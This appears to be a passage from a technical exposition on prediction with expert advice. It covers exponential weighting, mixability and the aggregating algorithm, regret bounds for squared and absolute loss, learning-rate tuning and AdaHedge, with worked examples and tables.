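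A limit on the experts' errors gives a tighter regret bound than a limit on the data. If the forecaster knows that no expert will miss by more than 10 degrees, the second-derivative condition allows η = 1/200. The bound falls to 200 × ln 10, about 460 squared degrees, or 1.3 a day over the year. If an expert misses by 15 degrees, the one-round inequality may fail for that day.

The same rates apply to forecasts of many numbers at once, such as the next day's 24 hourly temperatures, if the loss is the mean of the 24 squared errors. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019) prove this for lists of numbers and for functions in *Integral Mixability*. The forecaster averages the forecasts for each hour, using the same weights for every hour, and the regret bound does not grow with the number of hours.

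### Why absolute loss behaves differently

With absolute loss, the function exp(−η|z − y|) is not concave in z for any positive η, because it is convex on each side of its peak at the outcome y. When the forecasts differ but all lie on one side of the outcome, the loss of their weighted average equals the weighted average of their losses, which is greater than the mixture loss.

Under absolute loss, no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each outcome is 0 or 1, one expert always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 1. A forecast p loses p or 1 − p with equal probability, so its expected loss is 1/2 whatever p is, and every forecaster's expected total loss is T/2. The two experts' total losses add up to T, and the better expert's total is below T/2 by about 0.4 × √T on average. After 10,000 tosses, the forecaster's expected loss is 5,000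 and the better expert's is about 4,960, so the expected regret is about 40. After a million tosses it is about 400. At least one sequence must produce regret as large as the expectation, so any bound must grow with T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use the same approach, with many randomly guessing experts, to prove the square-root growth mentioned earlier.

Under squared loss, each expert still loses 0 or 1 per toss, so the better one still ends near 4,960. A constant forecast of 0.5 loses only 1/4 per toss, or 2,500 in total, so its regret is about −2,460. The better expert's random lead still grows like √T, but the reduction in loss from averaging grows in proportion to T.

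### Mixability and the aggregating algorithm

After its first step, the proof never uses the fact that p(t) is a weighted average. It needs only some forecast p that satisfies

exp(−η × loss of p) ≥ Σᵢ w(i,t) × exp(−η × loss of expert i)

for every possible outcome. A loss is mixable at rate η if such a forecast exists for all weights and all expert forecasts. The rest of the proof then gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η. Every exp-concave loss is mixable at the same rate, because the weighted average satisfies the inequality, but a loss may be mixable at a larger rate than the one at which it is exp-concave.

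In *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, Vovk (1999) describes his aggregating algorithm as a two-step merger. The forecaster first computes the exponential mixture of the experts' losses for each possible outcome. Vovk calls the resulting list of hypothetical losses a pseudoprediction, and usually no single forecast has exactly these losses. A substitution function then turns the list into a real forecast whose loss is no larger than the listed loss for any outcome.

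For squared loss on [0, 1], let m(y) be the exponential mixture if the outcome is y. When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, the forecast p must satisfy p² ≤ m(0) and (1 − p)² ≤ m(1). Each possible forecast z corresponds to the point (exp(−ηz²), exp(−η(1 − z)²)). These points form a curve, and a weighted mixture of experts is a weighted average of points on it. The forecaster needs a point on the curve that is at least as large as this average in both coordinates. Such a point always exists if the curve bulges away from the origin along its whole length. It does so at z exactly when η ≤ 1/(2z(1 − z)). The right-hand side is smallest at z = 1/2, where it equals 2, so squared loss is mixable for every η up to 2.

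Outcomes between 0 and 1 need no further restriction. Expanding the squares gives

(p − y)² − m(y) = p² − 2py + (1/η) × ln Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(2η × fᵢ × y − η × fᵢ²),

because the y² terms cancel. The logarithm of a sum of such exponentials is a convex function of y, and adding the linear term −2py keeps it convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. If the difference is at most zero for y = 0 and y = 1, it is therefore at most zero for every outcome between them. Haussler and colleagues likewise found that the same worst-case regret bound holds for binary outcomes and for outcomes anywhere in the interval.

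At η = 2 the regret is at most (1/2) × ln N, a quarter of the bound for the plain average. For ten experts, the bound is 1.15 instead of 4.6. On an interval of width B, the largest rate becomes 2/B² and the bound becomes (B²/2) × ln N. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a mixability rate of 1/2 for squared loss on the interval from −1 to 1, as the formula does for B = 2. The plain average also has a largest rate of 1/2 on an interval of width 1, but this match is a coincidence of scale.

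Knowing a limit on the errors can matter more than this factor of four. For the temperatures, the aggregating algorithm's regret bound on the full 40-degree interval is 800 × ln N. If no expert misses by more than 10 degrees, the plain average's bound is 200 × ln N.

### The forecast in closed form

Several forecasts may satisfy the two conditions. A natural choice makes p² − m(0) equal to (1 − p)² − m(1), so that the margin is the same at both ends. Solving for p gives

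p = 1/2 + (m(0) − m(1))/2,

or, written out for η = 2,

p = 1/2 + (1/4) × ln [ Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−2(1 − fᵢ)²) / Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−2fᵢ²) ].

Korotin and colleagues give the version for an arbitrary interval. Unlike the plain average, it requires two sums instead of one and uses the positions of both ends of the interval.

Take one expert with weight 0.9 that forecasts 0, and another with weight 0.1 that forecasts 1. Then

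m(0) = −(1/2) × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻²) = 0.045,

m(1) = −(1/2) × ln(0.9 × e⁻² + 0.1) = 0.753,

and p = 0.5 + (0.045 − 0.753)/2 = 0.146. If the outcome is 0, this forecast loses 0.021, and if it is 1, it loses 0.729. Both losses are 0.024 below the limit. The plain average of 0.1 loses 0.81 if the outcome is 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.753.

No correction applied to the weighted average can fix this. Suppose both experts forecast 0.1. The limits are then 0.01 for outcome 0 and 0.81 for outcome 1, and only a forecast of 0.1 satisfies both. A rule that uses only the weighted average must therefore give 0.1 whenever the average is 0.1. That includes the case where the experts forecast 0 and 1, in which 0.1 does not satisfy both limits. The aggregating forecast depends on how far apart the experts' forecasts are as well as on their average. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set the general result as an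 exercise and credit it to Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth.

The forecaster can also average on a different scale. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* describes transformations that make certain mixable losses exp-concave. The forecaster transforms the forecasts, takes their weighted average and transforms the result back.

### Which losses allow a constant bound

Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, give a formula for the best constant in front of ln N. Let a(z) be the loss of forecast z when the outcome is 0, and b(z) its loss when the outcome is 1. Under mild conditions on the two functions, the constant is the largest value over z of

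R(z) = (a′ × b′² − b′ × a′²) / (a′ × b″ − b′ × a″).

For squared loss, a = z² and b = (1 − z)². The numerator is 8z(1 − z) and the denominator is 4, so R(z) = 2z(1 − z), which has a maximum of 1/2. For absolute loss, both second derivatives are zero, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no finite constant.

The denominator is related to how the best forecast depends on the outcome's probability. Suppose the outcome is 1 with a known probability q. Under squared loss, the forecast with the smallest expected loss is q, so a small change in q changes the best forecast only slightly. Under absolute loss, the best forecast is 0 for q below 1/2 and 1 for q above it, and at q = 1/2 every forecast is equally good. Haussler and colleagues show that if the best forecast is unique for every q, the denominator is never negative and is not zero throughout any interval. If the denominator fails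 either condition, they prove, regret must grow at least like the square root of T log N. They also construct losses with a positive denominator and an unbounded R, for which their results give neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Mixability is also necessary for a bound of the form (ln N)/η. In *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2018) state that such a bound holds exactly when the region under the curve described above is convex. They apply this condition to forecasts that assign probabilities to several categories, such as a home win, a draw and an away win. The Brier loss sums the squared errors over all categories, and they show that its largest mixability rate is 1 for any number of categories. With two categories the Brier loss counts the same squared error twice, so a rate of 1 corresponds to the rate of 2 for squared loss.

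For a loss that is not mixable, the aggregating algorithm still gives a bound, but the bound multiplies the best expert's loss by a factor above 1. Under absolute loss with η = 1, the formula in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi limits the forecaster's total loss to 1.32 × (L* + ln N). If L*, the best expert's total loss, is 1,000, the bound allows a regret of more than 300.

### What plain averaging costs

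The increase in the regret bound from using plain averaging instead of Vovk's more elaborate forecasts depends on the loss. *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences* (Warmuth, 2006) lists the constants in front of ln N for both methods. Warmuth analysed plain averaging with Jyrki Kivinen.

| Loss, for data between 0 and 1 | Weighted average | Aggregating algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 1/2 |
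| Relative entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Hellinger | 1 | 0.71 |

Relative entropy loss is the logarithmic loss when outcomes are 0 or 1. Since exp(−loss) is then a probability, the average of the experts' probabilities satisfies the mixability inequality with equality, and a substitution function cannot improve on it. Under squared loss, the plain average still gives a bound of logarithmic form, but the constant is four times as large. Hellinger loss, which compares the square roots of probabilities, lies between these two cases.

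These constants are upper bounds on regret, and the algorithms' actual losses can differ by much less. Suppose one expert always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 0, and every outcome is 1. The plain average at η = 1/2 ends with a regret of 0.52, against a bound of 1.39. The aggregating algorithm at η = 2 ends with 0.28, against a bound of 0.35. The plain average at η = 2 does slightly better, with 0.26, although the proof does not cover it at that rate. The improvement on this easy sequence therefore comes from the faster learning rate, not from the substitution function, which ensures that the bound at η = 2 holds for every sequence.

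## What the number of experts costs

The regret bound (ln N)/η grows with the logarithm of the number of experts, N, and depends on nothing else about them. For data between 0 and 1, the bound is 2 ln N for the weighted average at η = 1/2 and (ln N)/2 for the aggregating algorithm at η = 2.

| Experts N | Weighted average, 2 ln N | Aggregating algorithm, (1/2) ln N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
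| 10 | 4.61 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 9.21 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 13.82 | 3.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.63 | 6.91 |

Squaring the number of experts, N, from a thousand to a million only doubles the bound. Whether the bound is small depends on the number of rounds, T. With 1,000 experts, the mean squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best expert by at most 0.138 over 100 rounds and 0.00138 over 10,000. An excess of 0.138 equals the loss from missing by 0.37 in every round, so the guarantee is weak over 100 rounds. For the aggregating algorithm, the limits are 0.035 and 0.00035. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives the same limit, (ln N)/(2T) per round, for a different algorithm.

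### Starting weights

The logarithm comes from the weight that the best expert has before the first round. Suppose the forecaster gives expert i a starting weight qᵢ instead of 1/N, with the qᵢ adding up to 1, and then multiplies by exp(−η × loss) as before. The proof of the upper bound changes only in its last step, where the term kept for expert i is now qᵢ × exp(−η × Lᵢ). The result is

forecaster's total loss ≤ Lᵢ + (1/η) × ln(1/qᵢ)

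for every expert i at once. With equal starting weights, ln(1/qᵢ) is ln N.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe the last term as a penalty added to the expert's total loss. Giving expert i a starting weight of qᵢ produces the same forecasts as starting with equal weights and giving that expert an initial loss of (1/η) × ln(1/qᵢ). Because the weights must add up to 1, lowering the penalty for one expert raises it for others. Suppose the forecaster trusts one of 1,000 experts and gives it a starting weight of 1/2. At η = 1/2, the penalty for that expert falls from 13.8 to 1.4. The other 999 share the remaining half equally, and the penalty for each rises from 13.8 to 15.2, so misplaced trust adds only 1.4 to the bound.

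Unequal weights also allow an infinite list of experts, for which equal weights do not exist. The list might contain a model that uses the last value of the series, one that uses the last two, and so on. The weights qᵢ = 1/(i × (i + 1)) add up to 1, and at η = 1/2 the penalty for expert i is 2 ln(i × (i + 1)). This is 1.4 for the first expert, 9.4 for the tenth and 27.6 for the thousandth. The last two penalties are about twice what equal weights on the first i experts would give. The forecaster does not have to decide in advance how far down the list the best expert lies.

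Experts may also join after the first round. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) treats a new expert as if it had copied the forecaster's own forecasts until it joined, so its past loss equals the forecaster's. If one expert joins in each round t, with a starting weight proportional to 1/t, the regret against that expert since it joined is at most (1/η) × (ln t + ln(1 + ln T)). With η = 1/2, this bound is 16.6 for an expert that joins in round 500 of 1,000. The forecaster does not need to know in advance how many experts will join.

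### Copies and near-copies

A pool of 1,000 experts often contains many versions of the same model. If k experts are tied for the best total loss L*, then the sum of exponentials in the proof is at least k × exp(−η × L*), and the regret bound falls to

(1/η) × ln(N/k).

If 100 of the 1,000 experts are exact copies of the best one, the bound at η = 1/2 falls from 2 ln 1,000 = 13.8 to 2 ln 10 = 4.6, because the copies together act as one expert with a starting weight of 1/10.

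Near-copies have slightly different totals, and a more general inequality covers them. The proof limits the forecaster's total loss to −(1/η) × ln(W(T)/N), where W(T) is the sum of the exponentials after the last round. By the minimisation that produced the weights, this limit is the smallest value that Σᵢ wᵢ × Lᵢ + D(w)/η takes over all weightings w, where D(w) is the relative entropy between w and equal weights. Hence

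forecaster's total loss ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ × Lᵢ + D(w)/η

for every w. Mourtada and Maillard state this for arbitrary starting weights. Spreading the weight equally over k experts gives D(w) = ln(N/k).

Suppose the best of 1,000 experts has a total loss of 50, and the best 100 average 51. The forecaster's loss is then at most 50 + 13.8 = 63.8 by comparison with the single best expert, and at most 51 + 4.6 = 55.6 by comparison with the best 100. The forecaster does not have to choose k or know which experts resemble one another, because the inequality holds for all weightings at once. Researchers call such results quantile bounds. *Efficient online algorithms for fast-rate regret bounds under sparsity* (2018) notes that they depend on the proportion of good experts instead of their total number. *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers* (2021) shows that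 some dependence on this proportion is unavoidable, because when losses are only assumed to be bounded, worst-case regret against the top fraction ε of experts must grow like the square root of T × ln(1/ε).

If 900 of the 1,000 experts are copies of one bad model, the best expert starts with a weight of only 1/1,000. Merging the copies leaves 101 experts and lowers the bound from 13.8 to 9.2. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, also merge experts that make identical forecasts. Their forecaster predicts whether a passage contains the evidence that answers a question, before a checker reveals whether it does. Each possible location of the evidence is an expert, which forecasts 1 for passages that contain the location and 0 for the rest. A document of 6,336 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the median in their data,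 has about 20 million possible locations. But if the candidate passages have only 90 different starting points and 90 different end points, the experts make at most 8,101 different sets of forecasts. Merging those with identical forecasts lowers 2 ln N from 33.6 to 18.0.

Merging is harder when the forecaster cannot tell in advance which experts will agree. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) describes earlier work by Gofer and colleagues on "branching experts", which forecast alike until they split. A large pool may contain only a few distinct experts, and the forecaster finds out which ones only as the rounds go by.

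### Poor experts

Every expert in the pool takes some of the starting weight, and the forecaster needs a few rounds to move it elsewhere. In the earlier example, one expert always forecasts 1, the other always forecasts 0, and every outcome is 1. Adding more experts that always forecast 0 brings the regret of the weighted average at η = 1/2 close to its bound.

| Experts | Total regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|
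| 2 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 7.72 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 12.32 | 13.82 |

With 1,000 experts, the first forecast is 0.001. The good expert's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of 1.65 per round, so it takes 14 rounds to reach half the total weight. Nearly all the regret arises in about the first 20 rounds. For large N, the total regret is about 2 ln N − 1.5, so the factor of 2 on ln N cannot be lowered for the weighted average at this learning rate.

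Enlarging a pool from 10 to 1,000 experts raises the regret bound by 9.2. Over 10,000 rounds, the larger pool has the lower guaranteed loss if its best expert beats the smaller pool's best by more than 0.00092 per round. Over 100 rounds, the margin has to exceed 0.092, which is large given that always forecasting 0.5 loses at most 0.25 per round.

### Lower bounds

No other method can avoid the logarithm. Haussler and colleagues prove that the aggregating algorithm's constant of 1/2 is the best possible when N and T are both large. Their adversary chooses outcomes and forecasts at random, so no expert has any skill. For squared loss, a fair coin decides whether each outcome is 0 or 1, and every expert forecasts either 1/2 − h or 1/2 + h in each round.

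Against a fair coin, every forecaster has an expected loss of at least 1/4 per round. Each expert does slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 1/4 + h². But an expert's loss in one round has a standard deviation of h, so its total over T rounds has a standard deviation of h√T. For large N, the luckiest of N experts ends about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average. The expected regret is therefore at least about

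h × √(2T ln N) − h² × T.

The choice h = √(ln N/(2T)) makes this as large as possible, and its value is then (1/2) × ln N.

Knowing T and all the experts' forecasts beforehand would not help the forecaster, because the coin would still be unpredictable. But the result is asymptotic, and with 1,000 experts the luckiest is on average 3.24 standard deviations ahead, compared with 3.72 from the formula. For that pool the construction gives a regret of about 2.6, below the upper bound of 3.45.

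Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain the logarithm more directly, with an argument that works for any loss. If there are eight experts, we can number them from 0 to 7 in binary and divide the rounds into three stages. In each stage, a different binary digit of an expert's number determines which of two groups it joins, and all members of a group make the same forecast. The forecaster therefore faces only two distinct experts in each stage, and an adversary can make it fall behind one of the groups by the worst-case regret for two experts. Whichever group does better in each stage, some expert belongs to the better group in all three, so the forecaster's regrets from the three stages add up against that expert. With N experts there are log₂ N stages, rounded down.

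Under squared loss, a stage can be a single round. One camp forecasts 0, the other forecasts 1, and the outcome is whichever value is farther from the forecaster's prediction. The forecaster loses at least 1/4 and the winning camp loses nothing. With 1,024 experts, the regret after ten rounds is at least 2.5, while the aggregating algorithm's bound is 3.47. Liu and Ding obtain the same 1/4 per round in their passage problem. The adversary places the evidence at random and picks passages that halve the set of possible locations, as in a binary search, so both answers are equally likely in every round.

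### Short runs

A rule with a good constant in front of ln N can still be suboptimal when T is small. Liu and Ding give an example with five experts and one round. Four experts forecast 1, the fifth forecasts 0, and the outcome is 0. Exponential weights starts with equal weights and forecasts 0.8, so its loss and its regret are both 0.64. Always forecasting 1/2 would have given a regret of 0.25. The aggregating algorithm forecasts 0.75 and has a regret of 0.56, only slightly better than the plain average.

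The constant forecast of 1/2 has a regret of at most T/4 after T rounds. Liu and Ding therefore forecast 1/2 throughout if T/4 is at most 2 ln N, and use exponential weights otherwise. This guarantees a regret of at most the smaller of T/4 and 2 ln N, but the forecaster has to know T in advance. With five experts, the constant forecast has the better guarantee for up to 12 rounds, and with 1,000 experts, for up to 55. These are worst-case comparisons, and a forecaster with a few good experts would usually lose more by ignoring them for 55 rounds than by starting with equal weights.

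### The best expert and the best mixture

All these bounds compare the forecaster with single experts, but a fixed mixture of experts can do far better than any one of them. Suppose expert A always forecasts 0.2, expert B always forecasts 0.9, and every outcome is 0.5. After 1,000 rounds, A's total loss is 90 and B's is 160. A mixture with weight 4/7 on A and 3/7 on B forecasts 0.5 and has zero loss.

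With exponential weights at η = 1/2, the forecast starts at 0.55 and passes close to the best mixture after about eight rounds. A keeps losing less than B and so keeps gaining weight, which moves the forecast on towards 0.2. The total loss after 1,000 rounds is 84.3. This satisfies the guarantee, since it is 5.7 less than the best expert's loss, but it is 84.3 more than the best mixture's. The inequality for arbitrary weightings does not guarantee a loss close to the best mixture's, because its first term is the weighted mean of the experts' losses. That mean is 120 for the weights 4/7 and 3/7, even though the forecast averaged with those weights loses nothing.

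Treating every mixture as an expert lets the forecaster compete with the best mixture, but the bound from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, (N/η) × ln(eηT/N), grows roughly in proportion to N. For 10,000 rounds and η = 1/2, this bound compares with the bound for the best single expert as follows.

| Experts | Regret against best expert | Regret against best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 144 |
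| 100 | 9.2 | 982 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 5,219 |

The last entry is useless, because always forecasting 1/2 guarantees a regret of at most 2,500.

For two experts, a grid of mixtures gives a smaller bound. Suppose the forecaster runs exponential weights for 1,000 rounds on 17 mixtures, which give A the weights 0, 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. One of these weights is within 1/32 of the best weight. Total squared loss is a quadratic function of the weight, so the loss at that grid point is at most 1,000/32², or about 1, above the minimum. Adding 2 ln 17 for choosing among the 17 mixtures gives a regret of at most 6.7, compared with 26 from the general formula. In the example above, the forecaster's total loss would be at most 6.7 instead of 84.3. Haussler and colleagues describe a similar method for logarithmic loss, with a grid spacing of about 1/√T, and credit it to Rissanen. The number of grid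 points grows exponentially with the number of experts, so the method suits only small pools.

A different kind of bound is better when there are many experts. *Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on ℓ¹-balls* (2011) studies combinations whose weights have absolute values summing to at most a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, these include every mixture. The regret under squared loss is then of order √(T ln N), which grows faster with T than the bound in the table but much more slowly with N. For 10,000 rounds, with the data shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, the paper's constants give about 1,320 for 100 experts, which is worse than 982. For 1,000 experts they give about 1,630, less than a third of 5,219.

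## Choosing the learning rate

For squared loss on an interval of width B, the weighted average has its best regret guarantee at η = 1/(2B²). A smaller rate increases the bound (ln N)/η, while a larger rate invalidates the one-round inequality that the proof depends on, and regret then grows in proportion to T on some sequences.

### Too slow and too fast

A higher learning rate makes the forecaster learn faster but also makes it more sensitive to noise. Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1, and one expert always forecasts 0 while another always forecasts 1. If every outcome is 1, the forecaster should move its weight to the second expert quickly. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, neither expert is better, and moving weight quickly makes the forecasts worse. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, suggests a similar pair of extreme inputs for understanding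 the rate.

On the alternating sequence, the two experts are level before each odd round, so the forecast is 1/2 and the loss is 1/4. The expert that forecasts 1 then leads by 1, and its weight rises to

p = 1/(1 + exp(−η)).

The forecast in the even round is therefore p. The outcome is 0, so the loss is p², and the experts' total losses are equal again. Over each pair of rounds, the forecaster loses 1/4 + p² and each expert loses 1. Regret grows in proportion to T when p² exceeds 3/4, or equivalently when η exceeds about 1.87. The table gives results for both sequences over 1,000 rounds.

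| Method | Regret, all outcomes 1 | Loss per pair, alternating | Regret, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, η = 0.005 | 38.8 | 0.50 | −249 |
| Weighted average, η = 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.51 | −244 |
| Weighted average, η = 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | −181 |
| Weighted average, η = 2 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 13 |
| Follow the leader | 0.25 | 1.25 | 125 |
| Aggregating algorithm, η = 2 | 0.28 | 0.94 | −30 |

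At η = 2 the weighted average has a regret of 13, although (ln 2)/η is only 0.35. The aggregating algorithm uses the same weights at the same rate and stays below its bound. In even rounds it forecasts 0.83 instead of 0.88, which is enough to bring the loss per pair below 1.

The figure of 1.87 is specific to this example and is not a general safety limit. Suppose instead that every outcome is 0 and the two experts swap forecasts of 1 and 0.8 each round. Each expert loses 1.64 per pair of rounds. At η = 1 the weighted average loses 1.652, because in every second round it has just moved weight towards the expert that is about to do worse. After 1,000 rounds its regret is 6.2, nine times (ln 2)/η. Here regret grows without limit once η exceeds 0.62. With forecasts of 1 and 0.98 the threshold is 0.51, and it falls towards 1/2 as the two forecasts approach each other. So for every rate above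 1/2, the weighted average's regret grows in proportion to T on some sequence, and the limit in the proof is exact.

These sequences are artificial, and a forecaster whose experts rarely make large errors may do better with a higher learning rate. The second example needs experts that miss by nearly the full width of the interval in every round. If no expert ever misses by more than 1/2, the exp-concavity condition permits η = 2.

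### A bound for every convex loss

Absolute loss is not exp-concave for any learning rate, and the mean loss does not benefit from averaging the forecasts. A different argument covers both cases. It requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and, if the forecaster announces an average, that the loss is convex in the forecast.

The starting point is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about bounded random variables. If X lies between 0 and 1, then for every number s

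ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s × E[X] + s²/8.

Let X be the loss of an expert drawn at random with the current weights, and set s = −η. Then E[X] is the mean loss, and dividing by −η gives

mean loss ≤ exponential mixture of the losses + η/8.

The mixture losses add up over the rounds as before, to at most L* + (ln N)/η, where L* is the best expert's total loss. The extra terms add up to ηT/8. Hence

total mean loss ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

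By Jensen's inequality, the same bound holds for the average forecast under any convex loss. A slow rate makes the first added term large, and a fast rate makes the second large. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

η = √(8 ln N / T),

and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2). This is the main bound for general losses in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

This rate depends on T, unlike the rate for squared loss. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds it is 0.136, and the regret bound is 33.9. Under squared loss, the weighted average of ten experts has a bound of 4.6 at η = 1/2 for any number of rounds. Swapping the two rates would make both bounds worse for N = 10 and T = 1,000.

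| η | Squared loss of the average forecast | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46.1 | 52.3 |
| 0.136 | 17.0 | 33.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 67.1 |
| 2 | no bound of this form | 251.2 |

Using the textbook square-root formula for squared loss therefore makes the regret bound almost four times larger than necessary. This factor grows with T because the formula keeps lowering the learning rate, even though squared loss doesn't require a lower rate.

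Each term of the general bound roughly matches the regret on some sequence. Suppose again that one expert always forecasts 0 and the other always forecasts 1, with regret measured in mean loss. When the outcomes alternate, each pair of rounds adds p − 1/2 to the regret, which is about η/4 for small η, or η/8 per round. When every outcome is 1, the regret levels off at about (ln 2)/η. A single sequence can produce both kinds of regret. For T = 1,000, the best rate is 0.0745 and the bound is 18.6. At that rate, the regret is 17.9 if the outcomes alternate for 900 rounds and are all 1 for the last 100.

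Other texts give regret bounds with larger constants for the same kind of algorithm. Hartline's analysis gives 2√(T ln N), or 96.0 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives √(2T ln N), or 67.9. Both analyses use cruder inequalities than Hoeffding's lemma and lead to smaller learning rates, but their bounds still grow in proportion to √(T ln N).

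### When the square-root bound is the relevant one

Forecasters who need the general bound include those judged by their mean loss, such as the gambler in Freund and Schapire's example who splits a stake among friends, and those who use absolute loss. For absolute loss with ten temperature forecasts in an interval 40 degrees wide, the bound on regret over a year is 40 × √(365 × ln 10 / 2), or about 820 degrees. That is 2.2 degrees a day, and the daily bound falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days.

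The third forecaster must choose a single expert in each round, as when the experts recommend different roads. Hartline shows why it must choose at random. If it follows a fixed rule, an adversary can predict each choice and give the chosen expert a loss of 1 and every other expert a loss of 0. The forecaster then loses T in total. At least one of the N experts is chosen in no more than T/N rounds, so that expert's total loss is at most T/N. With two experts, the regret is therefore at least T/2 under any fixed rule. Drawing the expert at random, with probabilities given by the exponential weights, reduces the expected regret to at most √(T ln N / 2).

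For the squared loss of an average forecast, the square-root bound is never the best available. Liu and Ding combine two guarantees, T/4 for always forecasting 1/2 and 2 ln N for exponential weights. The square-root bound is the geometric mean of these two, so it always lies between them.

The general bound also improves if the best expert is very good. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with

η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / L*))

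the regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. If the best of ten experts loses only 10 over 1,000 rounds, this is 9.1 instead of 33.9. If the best expert loses 500, it is 50.3, which is worse than the bound tuned to T. But nobody knows L* before the last round, and often nobody knows T either.

### When the number of rounds is unknown

Under squared loss, the best learning rate does not depend on T, so the forecaster does not need to know it. In the square-root regime, a forecaster who does not know T has to use something else in its place to set the rate.

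The simplest remedy, called the doubling trick, is to guess the number of rounds and restart with a doubled guess whenever it runs out. The forecaster runs exponential weights for one round, then for two, four, eight and so on. At the start of each period it resets all weights to 1/N and tunes η to the period's length. The bounds for successive periods grow by a factor of √2, so their sum is at most a constant times the last one. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the constant as √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.41, relative to the bound for known T. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this raises the regret bound from 33.9 to 116. The trick works for almost any algorithm with a tuned parameter, but every restart discards what the forecaster has learned about the experts.

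Lowering the rate gradually avoids the restarts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use the rate √(8 ln N / t) in round t and prove a regret of at most

2√(T ln N / 2) + √(ln N / 8),

which is 68.4 in the same example. The weights take the lazy form, in which the current rate applies to all past losses.

A later proof gives a smaller constant. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, use a lemma that Kalnishkan and V'yugin published in 2005. It states that if the rate never rises, the total mixture loss is no larger than it would have been with the final rate from the start. The total mixture loss is therefore at most L* + (ln N)/η(T), where η(T) is the rate in the last round. Adding the η/8 from each round gives

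regret ≤ (ln N)/η(T) + (1/8) × Σₜ η(t).

With η(t) = 2√(ln N / t), each of the two terms is at most √(T ln N)/2, because the sum of 1/√t over the first T rounds is at most 2√T. Their sum is therefore at most √(T ln N), which is 48.0 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) lists this as the best guarantee then known for an algorithm that is not given T in advance, once its gains between −1 and 1 are converted to losses between 0 and 1. This bound is √2 times the bound for an algorithm that is given T.

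### AdaHedge

A rate that depends only on t falls equally fast on easy and difficult data. If one expert is clearly better than the rest, the rate need not fall at all. AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues developed, lowers it only in response to observed losses.

The method keeps a running total of the difference between the mean loss and the exponential mixture of the losses. De Rooij and colleagues call this difference the mixability gap. It is never negative, and it is the quantity that Hoeffding's lemma limits to η/8 per round. The actual gap is often much smaller than η/8, for instance when the experts have similar losses or when one expert holds nearly all the weight. Let G(t) be the total of these gaps over the first t rounds. AdaHedge sets

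η(t) = (ln N) / G(t−1).

In the first round G is zero, so the rate is infinite and the method follows the leader, giving all experts equal weight because they are tied. Every positive gap then lowers the rate. The next table shows the method over four rounds of the alternating sequence, where one expert loses 1 and the other loses nothing each round.

| Round | η | Weight of the expert that loses 1 | Mean loss | Mixture loss | Gap | G |
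|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.661 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 1.085 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.371 | 0.129 | 0.768 |
| 4 | 0.902 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.871 |

If the alternation continues, the gaps approach η/8 and the rate approaches 2√(ln 2 / t), the same schedule that gave the √(T ln N) bound. After 1,000 rounds the rate is about 0.05 and the regret is about 13. AdaHedge reaches the appropriate rate for this difficult sequence without using T.

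The analysis starts by splitting the regret into two parts, the total mixture loss minus L*, and G(T). The lemma on falling rates limits the first part to (ln N)/η(T), which by the definition of the rate equals G(T−1). The regret is therefore at most 2G(T). De Rooij and colleagues then bound G by the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights. If V is the sum of these variances over all rounds, the regret is at most

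2√(V ln N) + (4/3) ln N + 2.

The variance is small in any round where the weight sits mostly on one expert. A second bound replaces V with a quantity that does not depend on the algorithm's own weights:

regret ≤ 2√( (L* × (T − L*) / T) × ln N ) + (16/3) ln N + 2.

For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, AdaHedge's regret bound is 62.3 in the worst case (L* = 500) and 23.8 when L* = 10. The constant terms contribute 14.3 to each figure, so the guarantee is weak on short runs.

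| Method, N = 10 and T = 1,000 | Regret bound for the mean loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed rate, T known | 33.9 |
| Doubling trick | 116 |
| η(t) = √(8 ln N / t), original proof | 68.4 |
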